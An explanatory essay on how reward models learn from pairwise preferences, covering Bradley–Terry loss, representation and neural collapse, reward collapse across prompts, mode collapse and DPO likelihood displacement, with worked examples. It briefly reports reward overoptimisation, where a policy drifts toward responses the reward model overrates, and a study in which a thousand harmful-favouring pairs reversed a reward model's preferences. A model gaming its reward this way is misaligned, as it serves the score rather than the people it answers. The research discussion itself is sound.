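# Representation collapse and low diversity in reward models trained on pairwise preferences

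## What does a reward model learn from pairs, and what is representation collapse?

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score text. Given a prompt and a response, it returns one number, which should be higher for responses people prefer. Most reward models learn from pairwise preferences, in which a person or, increasingly, another AI model has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Training the reward model is the middle stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that did much to turn language models from text completers into assistants such as ChatGPT.

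Before it computes the score, the model converts the text into a long vector of numbers called the hidden state. Representation collapse is a loss of variety in these vectors, in which different inputs share nearly the same vector or the vectors vary along only a few directions. Whether training on pairs causes this is an open question, as is whether it makes reward models easier to exploit. Both answers depend on which properties of the hidden state the training determines.

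### From pairs to a policy

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) divides the rest of the process into collecting preferences, fitting a reward model, and training a new policy against it.

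*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of a preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The record includes a preference for the Ramaphosa answer but no reason for it. Early work on language models instead had people choose among four completions, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). People also disagree about which answer is better, and Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons about helpful and harmless dialogue.

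For the reward model itself, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey, describes the standard construction. Developers take a language model, usually the SFT model, and attach a small linear layer to the hidden state at the last token. The reward of response y to prompt x is then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the hidden state and w, the reward head, is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and the network beneath it together.

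The policy is the language model that ends up answering users. It gives every possible response a probability π(y|x). In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. An unrestrained policy can drift far from the text on which the reward model is reliable, so developers subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

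KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), over responses y drawn from π

Here π₀ is a fixed reference policy, normally the SFT model. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. A response that has become ten times as likely as it used to be adds log 10, about 2.3, each time it turns up in the average. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Both Lambert and Liu and colleagues derive the policy that solves this problem exactly:

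π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one.

Reward overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation against the learned reward no longer improves, or even harms, the quality that the reward is meant to measure. The score still rises because the policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### What one pair fixes

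The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers the chosen response y⁺ to the rejected response y⁻ depend on the difference of their rewards, the reward margin:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Maximum likelihood then gives the Bradley–Terry loss, which for each pair is −log σ(margin).

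Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The margin is 1, the preference probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the person had picked the other response, the margin would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. At a margin of 3, the loss falls to 0.05. It never reaches zero at any finite margin, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly still produces a gradient, which shrinks as the margin grows.

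Adding 10 to both rewards makes them 11.2 and 10.2, but the margin is still 1, so the probability and the loss do not change. The added constant can be different for every prompt, so the training data never determine whether a score of 11.2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1.2 on another. The constant does not change the optimal policy either, because in the formula for π*, adding it to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. Doubling the two rewards, however, raises the margin to 2 and the probability to 0.88, and has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β.

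In terms of hidden states, the margin is w · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)). Liu and colleagues point out that when the hidden states are held fixed, fitting w is ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors. Anything the two hidden states have in common cancels in the subtraction, and only the part of the difference that lies along w affects the loss. The hidden state has 768 entries in the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in the largest GPT-3. A hidden state with 4,096 entries can move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the reward.

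So the loss does not directly constrain most of the vector. The other directions might keep the information they held after pretraining or lose it, and the reward alone would not show which. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, therefore examine the hidden state itself. They freeze the reward model and train separate linear classifiers, called probes, to predict six properties of the response from h(x, y): harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A probe can detect information in directions to which the reward head gives no weight.

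The preference label also carries little information. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B scores two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. A short, accurate answer gets 1.23, and a long answer that wrongly puts protein synthesis at the centre gets −0.92. The better answer is more accurate and more concise, so the margin of 2.15 could reflect accuracy, brevity or both. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) calls this sample-level causal ambiguity. The label records the choice but not the dimensions that decided it, so the model has to rely on patterns across similar samples. If one cue is enough to rank the training pairs, the model can reach a low loss using that cue alone.

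### Narrow and symmetric are different properties

Hidden states are narrow when they use few of the available directions. They are symmetric when the chosen and rejected responses in many pairs are at mirror-image positions around the same centre. A single pair can't show symmetry, because any two points mirror each other around their own midpoint.

Either property can hold without the other. Suppose the hidden states of three pairs lie on a single line, with the chosen responses at 5, 3 and 9 and the rejected ones at 4, 1 and 2. The reward model ranks every pair correctly using only one direction, the minimum needed to rank at all, but the midpoints are 4.5, 2 and 5.5, so the pairs have no shared centre. Now suppose there are a thousand pairs, each with its chosen response at a vector v and its rejected response at −v. Each pair's v points mostly in its own direction, with a small positive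 component along w. The ranking is again perfect and the mirror image is exact, but the hidden states spread over a thousand directions.

Both properties hold at once if all chosen responses share one point and all rejected responses share the opposite point. That would resemble neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach late in training, in which the features of each class shrink to a point. Reward models may not reach this state, since Lambert reports that they are most commonly trained for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

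*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes Bradley–Terry rewards as anti-symmetric, meaning that exchanging the two responses changes the sign of the reward difference. In the worked pair, 1.2 − 0.2 is 1 and 0.2 − 1.2 is −1. This follows from subtraction wherever the hidden states lie, so it isn't evidence about how they are arranged. Adding the same vector to both hidden states of a pair could move them far from any common centre without changing the margin.

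### Other things that go by the name of collapse

Three other phenomena are easy to confuse with representation collapse. They concern different objects, and each can occur while the reward model's hidden states remain varied.

| Phenomenon | What happens | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Representation collapse | Hidden states lose variety | Inside the reward model |
| Reward collapse | Rewards converge to the same distribution for every prompt | The reward model's scores |
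| Mode collapse | Responses become alike | The text that the policy generates |
| Likelihood displacement | Chosen responses become less probable during DPO | The policy's probabilities |

Reward collapse and representation collapse can each occur without the other because the reward depends on the hidden state only along a single direction, w. Hidden states could differ widely between prompts in directions at right angles to w and still give every prompt the same set of scores. It is also possible for each prompt to have a different distribution of scores when all the hidden states lie on one line.

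Mode collapse is the kind that users notice. The web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* lists symptoms such as poems that slide into rhyme when the user asked for none, and an inability to produce random numbers. In story-writing examples from Slocum and colleagues, a preference-trained model kept reusing the same name for a doctor. They attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, and their argument does not involve hidden states. Suppose 80% of people prefer one response to another. The reward margin that reproduces this split is log(0.8/0.2), or log 4. If the reference policy finds both responses equally likely and β is 0.1, the formula for π* gives odds of 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, so the majority's favourite appears 99.9999% of the time. Even a reward model that captured the 80/20 split perfectly would lead to this result. A real training run may stop short of this exact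 optimum, but the calculation shows that uniform outputs are not evidence of uniform representations in the reward model.

The remaining case involves direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that does without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues give the derivation. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin, by the same invariance as before. What remains is a Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the rewards:

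−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Again, the loss depends only on a difference. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 2 and that of the rejected response falls by 10, the gap widens by 8 and the loss improves, even though the chosen response has become about seven times less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports such joint declines in Pythia-410M, a small open model. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" and examines where the lost probability goes. In its experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct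 to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The decline also tends to persist. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. Adding a loss term that trains the policy to imitate chosen responses seems to limit the decline. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that the reward of chosen responses stayed within 0.08 of zero while that of rejected responses reached −14.2, but it did not include a comparison run without the term.

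Of these phenomena, likelihood displacement is the most likely to be mistaken for representation collapse, because it is related to hidden states. Razin and colleagues derive, under the simplifying assumption that hidden states are free parameters, that the chosen response loses more probability the more its hidden states resemble those of the rejected one. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses from the training data largely prevented the fall in refusals. But their measure sums the policy's hidden states over all the tokens of a response, whereas a reward model computes its score from the vector at the last token. Also, in their account, similarity between the two responses is a cause of the lost probability, while in representation collapse it would be a result of training.

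## Why might the pairwise loss produce narrow, symmetric representations?

Training moves the hidden states by following the gradient of the loss, and for the Bradley–Terry loss this gradient is simple. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, so that the margin is m = w · (h⁺ − h⁻). The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the chain rule gives

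gradient for h⁺ = −σ(−m) · w

gradient for h⁻ = +σ(−m) · w

A gradient descent step of size η moves the chosen response's hidden state by ησ(−m)w and the rejected response's by −ησ(−m)w. The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong ranking, so misranked pairs move the most.

The gradient always moves hidden states along w, whether a pair is about the South African president or mitochondria, and whatever made the better answer better. This is the main reason to expect narrow representations. The two hidden states in a pair also move by equal and opposite steps, which hints at symmetry. But these steps leave the pair's midpoint unchanged, and nothing in the gradient draws the midpoints of different pairs together. The argument that the midpoints should meet comes from research on classifiers.

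### Neural collapse in classifiers

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after the classifiers had stopped making errors on their training images. They used three network designs and seven standard datasets, and recorded each network's "features", the vector it computes just before its last linear layer, which has the same role as the hidden state in a reward model. The terminal phase begins when training error first reaches zero, which they took in practice to mean a training accuracy of 99.6% on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets. The loss can still fall after that point, and as it did, the features settled into a very regular arrangement with four properties. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of each property in a reward model, with "chosen" and "rejected"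 as the two classes.

| Property | In a classifier | In a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| NC1, variability collapse | The features of each class shrink to the class mean | All chosen responses share one hidden state and all rejected responses share another |
| NC2, symmetric means | The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles | The two points lie opposite each other |
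| NC3, self-duality | Each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean | The line through the two points is parallel to w |
| NC4, nearest centre | The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean | A response scores above the midpoint if it is nearer the chosen point |

Under NC2, the cosine of the angle between any two of the C class means is −1/(C−1). The angle is therefore about 96° for ten classes, 120° for three and 180° for two. These are the widest angles that C vectors can have if all the angles between them are equal.

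For two classes, however, NC2 holds automatically, because any two vectors are equal and opposite once centred on their mean. A single pair can't show symmetry for the same reason. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves the general result that if K vectors have equal lengths after centring, their average pairwise cosine is always exactly −1/(K−1). Abrahao withdraws some evidence from an earlier version of the paper on these grounds. Finding that a reward model's average chosen and average rejected hidden states are opposite after centring would therefore not be evidence of collapse. NC1 and NC3 could still fail.

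The effect of neural collapse also depends on what the classes are. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* treats the reward model as a classifier that receives both responses and predicts which one the person preferred. Its prediction depends on h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, so neural collapse in this classifier would make that difference the same for every pair. The hidden states could still vary, since anything the two responses share cancels. All the chosen responses would have the same hidden state only if something else also made the midpoint between h⁺ and h⁻ the same for every pair.

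### An idealised model that ends at two points

A penalty on the size of the hidden states is enough to do this. The model below is an illustration rather than a published result. It makes four assumptions:

- Each hidden state is a free vector, which training can place anywhere.
- Each hidden state h carries a penalty of (λ/2)|h|², where |h| is its length.
- The reward head w is fixed.
- Each response occurs in exactly one pair.

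Theorists often explain neural collapse using the free-vector assumption, which they call the unconstrained features model. This model leaves out the network that computes the features. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) points out that such features exist only for the training examples, so the model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

The objective for one pair is

−log σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)) + (λ/2)(|h⁺|² + |h⁻|²)

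At the minimum, the pull of the penalty balances the push of the loss, which gives

h⁺ = σ(−m) · w/λ and h⁻ = −σ(−m) · w/λ

The two hidden states are mirror images around zero, and both lie on the line through w. Putting them back into the definition of the margin gives

m = 2k · σ(−m), with k = |w|²/λ

The left side rises with m and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. It is about 0.675 for k = 1, 2.13 for k = 10 and 3.91 for k = 100. A weaker penalty allows a larger margin. The equation does not depend on the prompt or the text of the responses, so every pair has the same margin. If w has length 1 and k is 10, every chosen response is 1.06 units along w and every rejected response is 1.06 units in the opposite direction. Neither has any component perpendicular to w, so the hidden state records only whether a response was chosen.

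Splitting the penalty into two parts shows where this arrangement comes from. With c for the midpoint of a pair and d for the difference h⁺ − h⁻,

|h⁺|² + |h⁻|² = 2|c|² + |d|²/2

The loss depends only on the part of d that lies along w. The penalty shrinks everything else to zero, including the midpoint and the part of d at right angles to w. Narrowness and symmetry therefore both come from the penalty, and the pairwise loss only keeps the part of d along w from vanishing. Replacing the penalty with a strict limit on length would have the same result, because the best position for a chosen response would then be as far along w as the limit allows. Many language models apply normalisation layers before their last linear layer, and these act somewhat like such a limit.

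The result changes little if training can also change w, subject to a penalty of (μ/2)|w|², and the other terms are averages over the pairs. The best solution still has two opposite points, and the margin m now satisfies σ(−m) = √(λμ/2). When λ and μ are both 0.1, the margin is about 2.58. If λμ is 1/2 or more, the penalties dominate and all the hidden states and w become zero.

### Rankings and disagreement

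This result depends on the assumption that each response occurs in only one pair. Suppose people rank three responses A over B over C, and the reward model trains on all three pairs. Training pushes A along w twice, because A wins both of its comparisons, and pushes C twice in the opposite direction. B loses to A and beats C, and at the minimum these two pushes cancel exactly. For k = 10, the rewards of A, B and C are about 1.76, 0 and −1.76. The hidden states still lie on a line, but they now occupy three points.

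For any set of comparisons in the model, each hidden state is a sum of pushes along w, so it lies on the line along w. The pushes from every comparison add up to zero, so the hidden states for each prompt are centred on zero. The number of distinct points on the line depends on the pattern of comparisons. A dataset with many different patterns would spread the hidden states along the line, so the arrangement would be narrow without forming two clusters.

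Ordinal regression, which predicts ordered grades such as one to five stars, has a similar solution. *Ordered Neural Collapse*, a theoretical study from Kyoto University, also uses free vectors. It finds that when every grade has the same number of examples, the features of each grade shrink to their mean, and the means lie along a single axis aligned with the classifier's direction. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) contrasts this line with the equal spacing that suits unordered classes. The parallel isn't exact, because a grade means the same thing for every input, while a preference label ranks a response only against others to the same prompt.

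Disagreement between people spreads the points further. Suppose a fraction q of raters prefer y⁺. Training on all their labels changes the push on h⁺ from σ(−m)w to (q − σ(m))w, and the margin in the penalised model becomes the solution of

m = 2k · (q − σ(m))

For k = 10, the margin is still 2.13 for a unanimous pair, but it is 1.08 when 80% of people agree and zero when they are evenly split. Pairs with different levels of agreement therefore end at different places on the line.

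Some developers build such levels into the labels. Cohere did this for the reward model it used to train its language model Command A, giving some pairs soft labels, which are target probabilities in place of a plain "preferred". According to *Command A* (2025), the second stage of training used about 350,000 high-quality samples, with labels based partly on the strength of human preferences. The most reliable pairs had a constant label of 0.999, and reliable ties had 0.5. Soft labels also give the margin m a finite target even without a penalty, because the loss is lowest when σ(m) equals the label q. That target is 6.91 for a label of 0.999 and zero for a tie.

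### Without the penalty

With hard labels and no penalty, the idealised model has no minimum. The margin always has room to grow, and it does so more and more slowly. If a pair starts at a margin of zero and receives small, steady updates, the margin after time t satisfies

m + eᵐ = 1 + at

where a depends on the learning rate and the length of w. Reaching a margin of 6 takes more than 18 times as long as reaching 3. The hidden states get longer as they move apart along w, a prediction that measured norms can test.

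The components of the hidden states at right angles to w receive no gradient, so they keep their variety from pretraining. Suppose the hidden states have 4,096 entries and start with a variance of 1 in every direction, w has length 1, and training separates each pair by a margin of 3. The two responses in each pair move 1.5 units in opposite directions along w, which raises the variance in that direction by 2.25. That direction then accounts for less than 0.1% of the total variance. The reward model could rank every pair with confidence while its hidden states stayed almost as varied as before.

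Regression experiments support the view that collapse depends on weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of a network's weights. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that predict numbers, using six datasets. Two of the tasks, predicting a person's age from a photograph and a car's speed from a camera image, had a single target, as a reward model does. The loss was squared error, so the match to preference training is only partial. With weight decay, the features in these two tasks collapsed onto a line in the direction of the last layer's weights. Without weight decay the collapse disappeared, and even a small amount brought it back.

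Andriopoulos and colleagues' theory, which treats features as free vectors, gives the same answer. With penalties on the features and the last layer, the best feature vector for an example is a multiple of w, and its length is proportional to the target's distance from the average. Without penalties, the features can have any component perpendicular to w, so infinitely many solutions are equally good. They conclude that the collapse comes from regularisation, not regression itself. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse also occurs in layers below the last one, where the collapsed features keep the covariance structure of the targets. For a reward model with one target, that structure would be a single variance.

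However, weight decay penalises the network's weights, whereas the idealised model penalises the hidden states directly. Andriopoulos and colleagues also ran their experiments with a direct penalty on the features and obtained the collapse that the theory predicts. It is less clear how strongly ordinary weight decay effectively penalises hidden states in a large language model.

### Shared weights

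In a real reward model, one network computes all the hidden states, so a step on one pair moves the hidden states of every other response. Let J(z) be the matrix of derivatives of the hidden state of response z with respect to the network's weights, and write J⁺ and J⁻ for the two responses in the pair. For a small step, the hidden state of z changes by

Δh(z) = η · σ(−m) · J(z)(J⁺ − J⁻)ᵀ · w

The matrices multiplying w generally change its direction. Components perpendicular to w can therefore change even though the loss has no direct gradient along them, and a pair's midpoint can move. When two responses are very similar, their matrices nearly cancel, which makes the update smaller.

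We can't tell from the formula alone whether this helps or hinders collapse. If J(z) is similar for all good responses, each pair moves their hidden states in a common direction, and they could converge without any penalty. If J(z) differs widely between topics, the updates could leave the variety from pretraining mostly intact. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) calls the free-vector assumption a "significant simplification" of the nonlinear network. In fine-tuning, the assumption also ignores that a reward model starts from a language model whose hidden states already carry a great deal of information.

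### Does real training get that far?

Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 passes over ImageNet and 350 over the other datasets. Andriopoulos and colleagues used up to 1.5 million passes for one robotics task with only 1,000 examples. Lambert reports that reward models are usually trained for one pass over their data.

In the free-vector model, one pass over the data barely changes the hidden states. Training updates each pair's hidden states once, and in that step the penalty shrinks the pair's midpoint by a fraction ηλ. If ηλ is 0.001, the midpoint needs about 693 such steps to halve. If a reward model does collapse within one epoch, the cause must be the shared weights, through which training on one pair also moves the hidden states of other pairs. The free-vector calculation can describe where very long training might lead, but not how the hidden states change during a single epoch.

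A single pass is also unlikely to reach the terminal phase. During the first epoch, every pair is new to the model, so its accuracy on incoming pairs is close to its accuracy on unseen data. Disagreement between people limits that accuracy, which is very unlikely to reach 99.9% on a dataset as contested as HH-RLHF. To reach zero error on noisy labels, a reward model would have to memorise individual pairs, which normally requires training on them more than once.

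Cohere's *Command A* reports memorisation and a catastrophic collapse in its reward model's performance on a second epoch. In the image classifiers, by contrast, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between zero training error and the last epoch. In Cohere's report, "collapse" means a fall in performance, which doesn't show what happened to the hidden states. A model that memorises its pairs may also be moving towards neural collapse, but overfitting could lower performance without any loss of variety.

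### How far the idea carries over to language models

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which neural collapse usually appears. Next-token prediction breaks all four, for reasons the paper explains, but preference pairs satisfy two of them.

| Condition | Next-token prediction | Reward model trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Few classes for the size of the vector | Fails: tens of thousands of tokens | Holds: two classes |
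| Equal numbers of examples | Fails: some tokens are far more common | Holds: one chosen and one rejected response per pair |
| Labels without noise | Fails: the same text can continue in different ways | Fails: people disagree |
| Training past zero error | Fails: a few epochs at most | Fails: usually one epoch |

They then trained 230 small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple synthetic children's stories, for one, three or ten epochs. The models ranged from 3.4 million to 205 million parameters. Even in these poor conditions, the hidden states that preceded the same next token became less varied as the models grew and trained for longer, and stronger weight decay increased the effect. The class means did not line up with the classifier's weights, so NC3 did not develop. This makes it less likely that neural collapse carries over simply to reward models, because NC3 is what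 would put all the hidden states on the line through w. Variability also fell early and levelled off before the other measures did. The study did not cover preference training, but its results suggest that a reward model trained for only one epoch might become somewhat narrower without approaching the symmetric arrangement.

Abrahao found less collapse in pretrained models. In 13 of 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, 79–91% of the variance in hidden states was between contexts that led to the same next token. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 69%, whose features were also unusual in other ways. Perfect neural collapse would reduce this share to zero. Collapse also did not increase steadily with training. When Abrahao grouped tokens into broad categories, the share of variance between categories in Pythia models peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, fell to 5–7% by the middle of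 training, then partly recovered in four of the six sizes. These results suggest that preference training starts from hidden states far from collapse, although the study measured the layer just below the last and reward models use the last layer.

The title of Abrahao's paper refers to a lower limit on this variety. If the choice between two tokens depends on context, the hidden states must differ between contexts by enough for a linear layer to make that choice. For a category of two tokens, the theorem is

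D ≥ 16 · q̄(1 − q̄) · I / R²

where D is the total variance of the hidden states in the category, q̄ is the average probability of one token, and I is the information that context carries about the choice. R is an upper limit on the length of the difference between the tokens' weight vectors. With q̄ = 1/2, I = 0.1 and R = 1, the variance must be at least 0.4. Abrahao tested a slightly stronger form of the inequality on 286 token pairs, and it held for all of them, although the variance was typically 21 times the minimum. For categories with more than two tokens, the limit is still a conjecture.

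The last step of the proof also applies directly to reward models. Since the reward is w · h, the variance of the rewards can't exceed |w|² times the total variance of the hidden states. If the rewards of chosen responses have a standard deviation of 2 and w has length 1, the hidden states of those responses must have a total variance of at least 4, so they can't all be the same point. This rules out complete neural collapse in any reward model that gives chosen responses different scores. It doesn't rule out an extremely narrow representation, because the hidden states could still all lie on a single line.

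No published study appears to have measured NC1 to NC4 in a reward model trained on preference pairs. The closest evidence comes from *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which further fine-tuned strong reward models, originally trained on 26 million pairs, on narrow sets of preferences. Fine-tuning on a thousand pairs that favoured harmful responses reversed the models' preferences. In a Llama-based reward model, the angle between the representations of sound and harmful responses at the scored token shrank from 27.6° to 3.5°. The angle also shrank when the new pairs merely favoured politeness. Full fine-tuning gave the same result as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

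This looks like representation collapse, but it doesn't match neural collapse, which removes variety within each class and keeps the classes apart. In the idealised model, reversing every label would swap the two points, but here the difference between the groups shrank. The angles can't have been measured from the midpoint of the two groups, because they would then have been 180° both before and after. They depend on how much the two sets of vectors have in common, so a larger shared component could reduce the angle even if the difference between the groups stayed the same. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the reward margin on held-out pairs also fell, from 37.06 to between 2.63 and 3.56. The original angle was only 27.6°, so the sound and harmful responses still shared a large common component after 26 million pairs, which the penalised free-vector model would have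 reduced to zero.

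## Why can different prompts end up with the same set of rewards?

In the penalised model above, three ranked responses receive rewards of about 1.76, 0 and −1.76 whatever the prompt is. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a similar result for the rewards without assuming anything about hidden states. In what they call reward collapse, the rewards for each prompt's responses converge to the same distribution late in training, even when the prompts have nothing in common.

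### How the prompt drops out

In this setting, each prompt has n responses, ranked from best to worst. Training maximises the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs in which response i ranks above response j. The utility function U increases with the difference between the two rewards. If U(z) = log σ(z), this is the same as minimising the Bradley–Terry loss.

The argument assumes that rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and that the network is flexible enough to give any response any reward in that range. Nothing then ties the rewards for one prompt to those for another, so training can solve a separate problem for each prompt:

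maximise the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all i ranked above j, with every reward between 0 and 1

The solution to this problem depends only on n and U, not on the prompt or the text of the responses, so any two prompts with the same number of responses get the same rewards.

With three responses, raising the best reward and lowering the worst can only increase the differences between rewards, so these two end at 1 and 0. The middle reward b is then the value that maximises U(1 − b) + U(b). If U is strictly concave, meaning that each further increase in the difference adds less than the one before, that value is 0.5. Under a logarithmic utility, for example, b = 0.5 gives a total of −1.39 and b = 0.8 gives −1.83.

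Four responses get rewards of 1, a, 1 − a and 0. For the logarithm, setting the derivative to zero gives 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so the rewards are 1, about 0.72, about 0.28 and 0. Both sets are symmetric about one half because replacing every reward r with 1 − r and reversing the order leaves the differences unchanged.

With a utility such as the logarithm, different prompts end up with nearly the same set of rewards even if training only brings the total close to its maximum. In the three-response example, if the outer rewards stay at 1 and 0 and the total is within 0.01 of its maximum, the middle reward must be within 0.05 of one half.

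### Stories and capital cities

Song and colleagues contrast a prompt that asks for a short story about the user's best friend with one that asks for the capital of New Zealand. Stories can be better or worse by degrees, so their rewards should cover a continuous range. Answers to the factual question are right or wrong, so their rewards should be either high or low. If both prompts end up with the same distribution of rewards, it must be wrong for at least one of them.

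Suppose two answers correctly name Wellington, two wrongly name Auckland, and a rater ranks all four, using style to order answers that are equally correct. Under the logarithmic utility, the two correct answers differ by 0.28, and the worse correct answer scores 0.45 above the better wrong one. The style difference is therefore more than half as large as the difference between right and wrong. If a developer trains a policy on these rewards with β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred Wellington answer over the other by about 16.

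### What the shared distribution looks like

The utility determines how the rewards are distributed. For several utilities, Song and colleagues derive the distribution that the rewards approach as the number of responses grows. The table also includes the log-sigmoid utility of the Bradley–Terry loss, calculated for the same range from 0 to 1.

| Utility of a difference z | Rewards of four responses | Limit with many responses |
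|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Half at 0 and half at 1 |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | U-shaped, with about 41% within 0.1 of an end |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | Even spread from 0 to 1 |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | About 77% exactly at the ends, the rest spread almost evenly |

The U-shaped limit is the arcsine distribution, also known as Beta(½, ½). Utilities that penalize small differences more severely spread the responses further apart, and −1/z does this most strongly. The linear utility doesn't spread them, because raising a given response's reward by 0.1 changes the utility by the same amount wherever the reward starts. Every response above the median therefore gets a reward of 1, and every response below it gets 0.

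The set of rewards that a Bradley–Terry reward model could collapse to depends on how wide the reward range is. With a range from 0 to 1, the optimal rewards for four responses form two clusters. The best two responses tie, so the rewards don't reproduce the full ranking. The ties disappear once the range is wider than log 3, or about 1.10. With a range from 0 to 10, the four rewards are 10, 6.68, 3.32 and 0, which are nearly evenly spaced.

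The convergence to a shared distribution has been observed as well as derived. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* documents it in the terminal phase of training, which begins only once a model fits its training data without error. When preferences are noisy, reaching this point requires memorising the data over several passes, so the result may not apply to reward models trained for a single pass.

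### A different utility for each kind of prompt

The prompt doesn't affect the distribution of rewards because every prompt has the same utility, so Song and colleagues propose choosing the utility according to the prompt. They use U(z) = z for closed-ended prompts, which pushes rewards toward the two extremes, and −1/z for open-ended prompts, which spreads rewards out. Prompts that mix the two kinds get the log-sigmoid. This provably allows different prompts to have different reward distributions even when the model fits all its training rankings, and they report that it significantly reduced reward collapse in their experiments.

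However, this method sets the shape of the reward distribution in advance instead of learning it from the responses. If only one of eight answers to a factual question is correct, the linear utility still gives the top reward to four answers, three of them wrong. All closed-ended prompts with eight answers still share one reward distribution. Someone also has to classify every training prompt, and misclassifying a story prompt would give its responses the rewards meant for a factual question.

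Ratings can supply the missing information more directly. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned both the differences between the ratings for a prompt and their average, while another learned only the differences. Each then chose the 30% of responses it scored highest from a pool covering many new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the first version's choices were rated 0.118 points higher on average than the second's, although it ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly within prompts (75.3% against 76.1%). A third version, trained on averages shuffled between prompts, did about as badly as the second. This suggests that the gain came from learning which prompts had better responses, not simply from having an extra target.

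The approach needs ratings on a common scale, which pairwise datasets often lack. It also teaches the model only the average reward for each prompt, but whether the rewards form two clusters or a continuous range depends on the differences between individual ratings.

### Single pairs, unbounded rewards and disagreement

With one pair per prompt, bounded rewards become 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Every prompt then has the same margin, as in the penalised model, so the rewards for two stories of almost equal quality differ as much as those for "Wellington" and "Auckland" when the question is New Zealand's capital. The more detailed predictions about the distribution's shape apply only when people rank several responses to the same prompt.

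The usual reward head has no upper or lower limit, so training with the Bradley–Terry loss has no fixed set of rewards to converge to. If training could move each reward freely, the gaps between successively ranked responses would keep growing, and the ratios between those gaps would approach 1. Different prompts would then approach the same evenly spaced pattern, even though the rewards themselves never settled. But the gaps grow only with the logarithm of training time, so initial differences could last far beyond one epoch.

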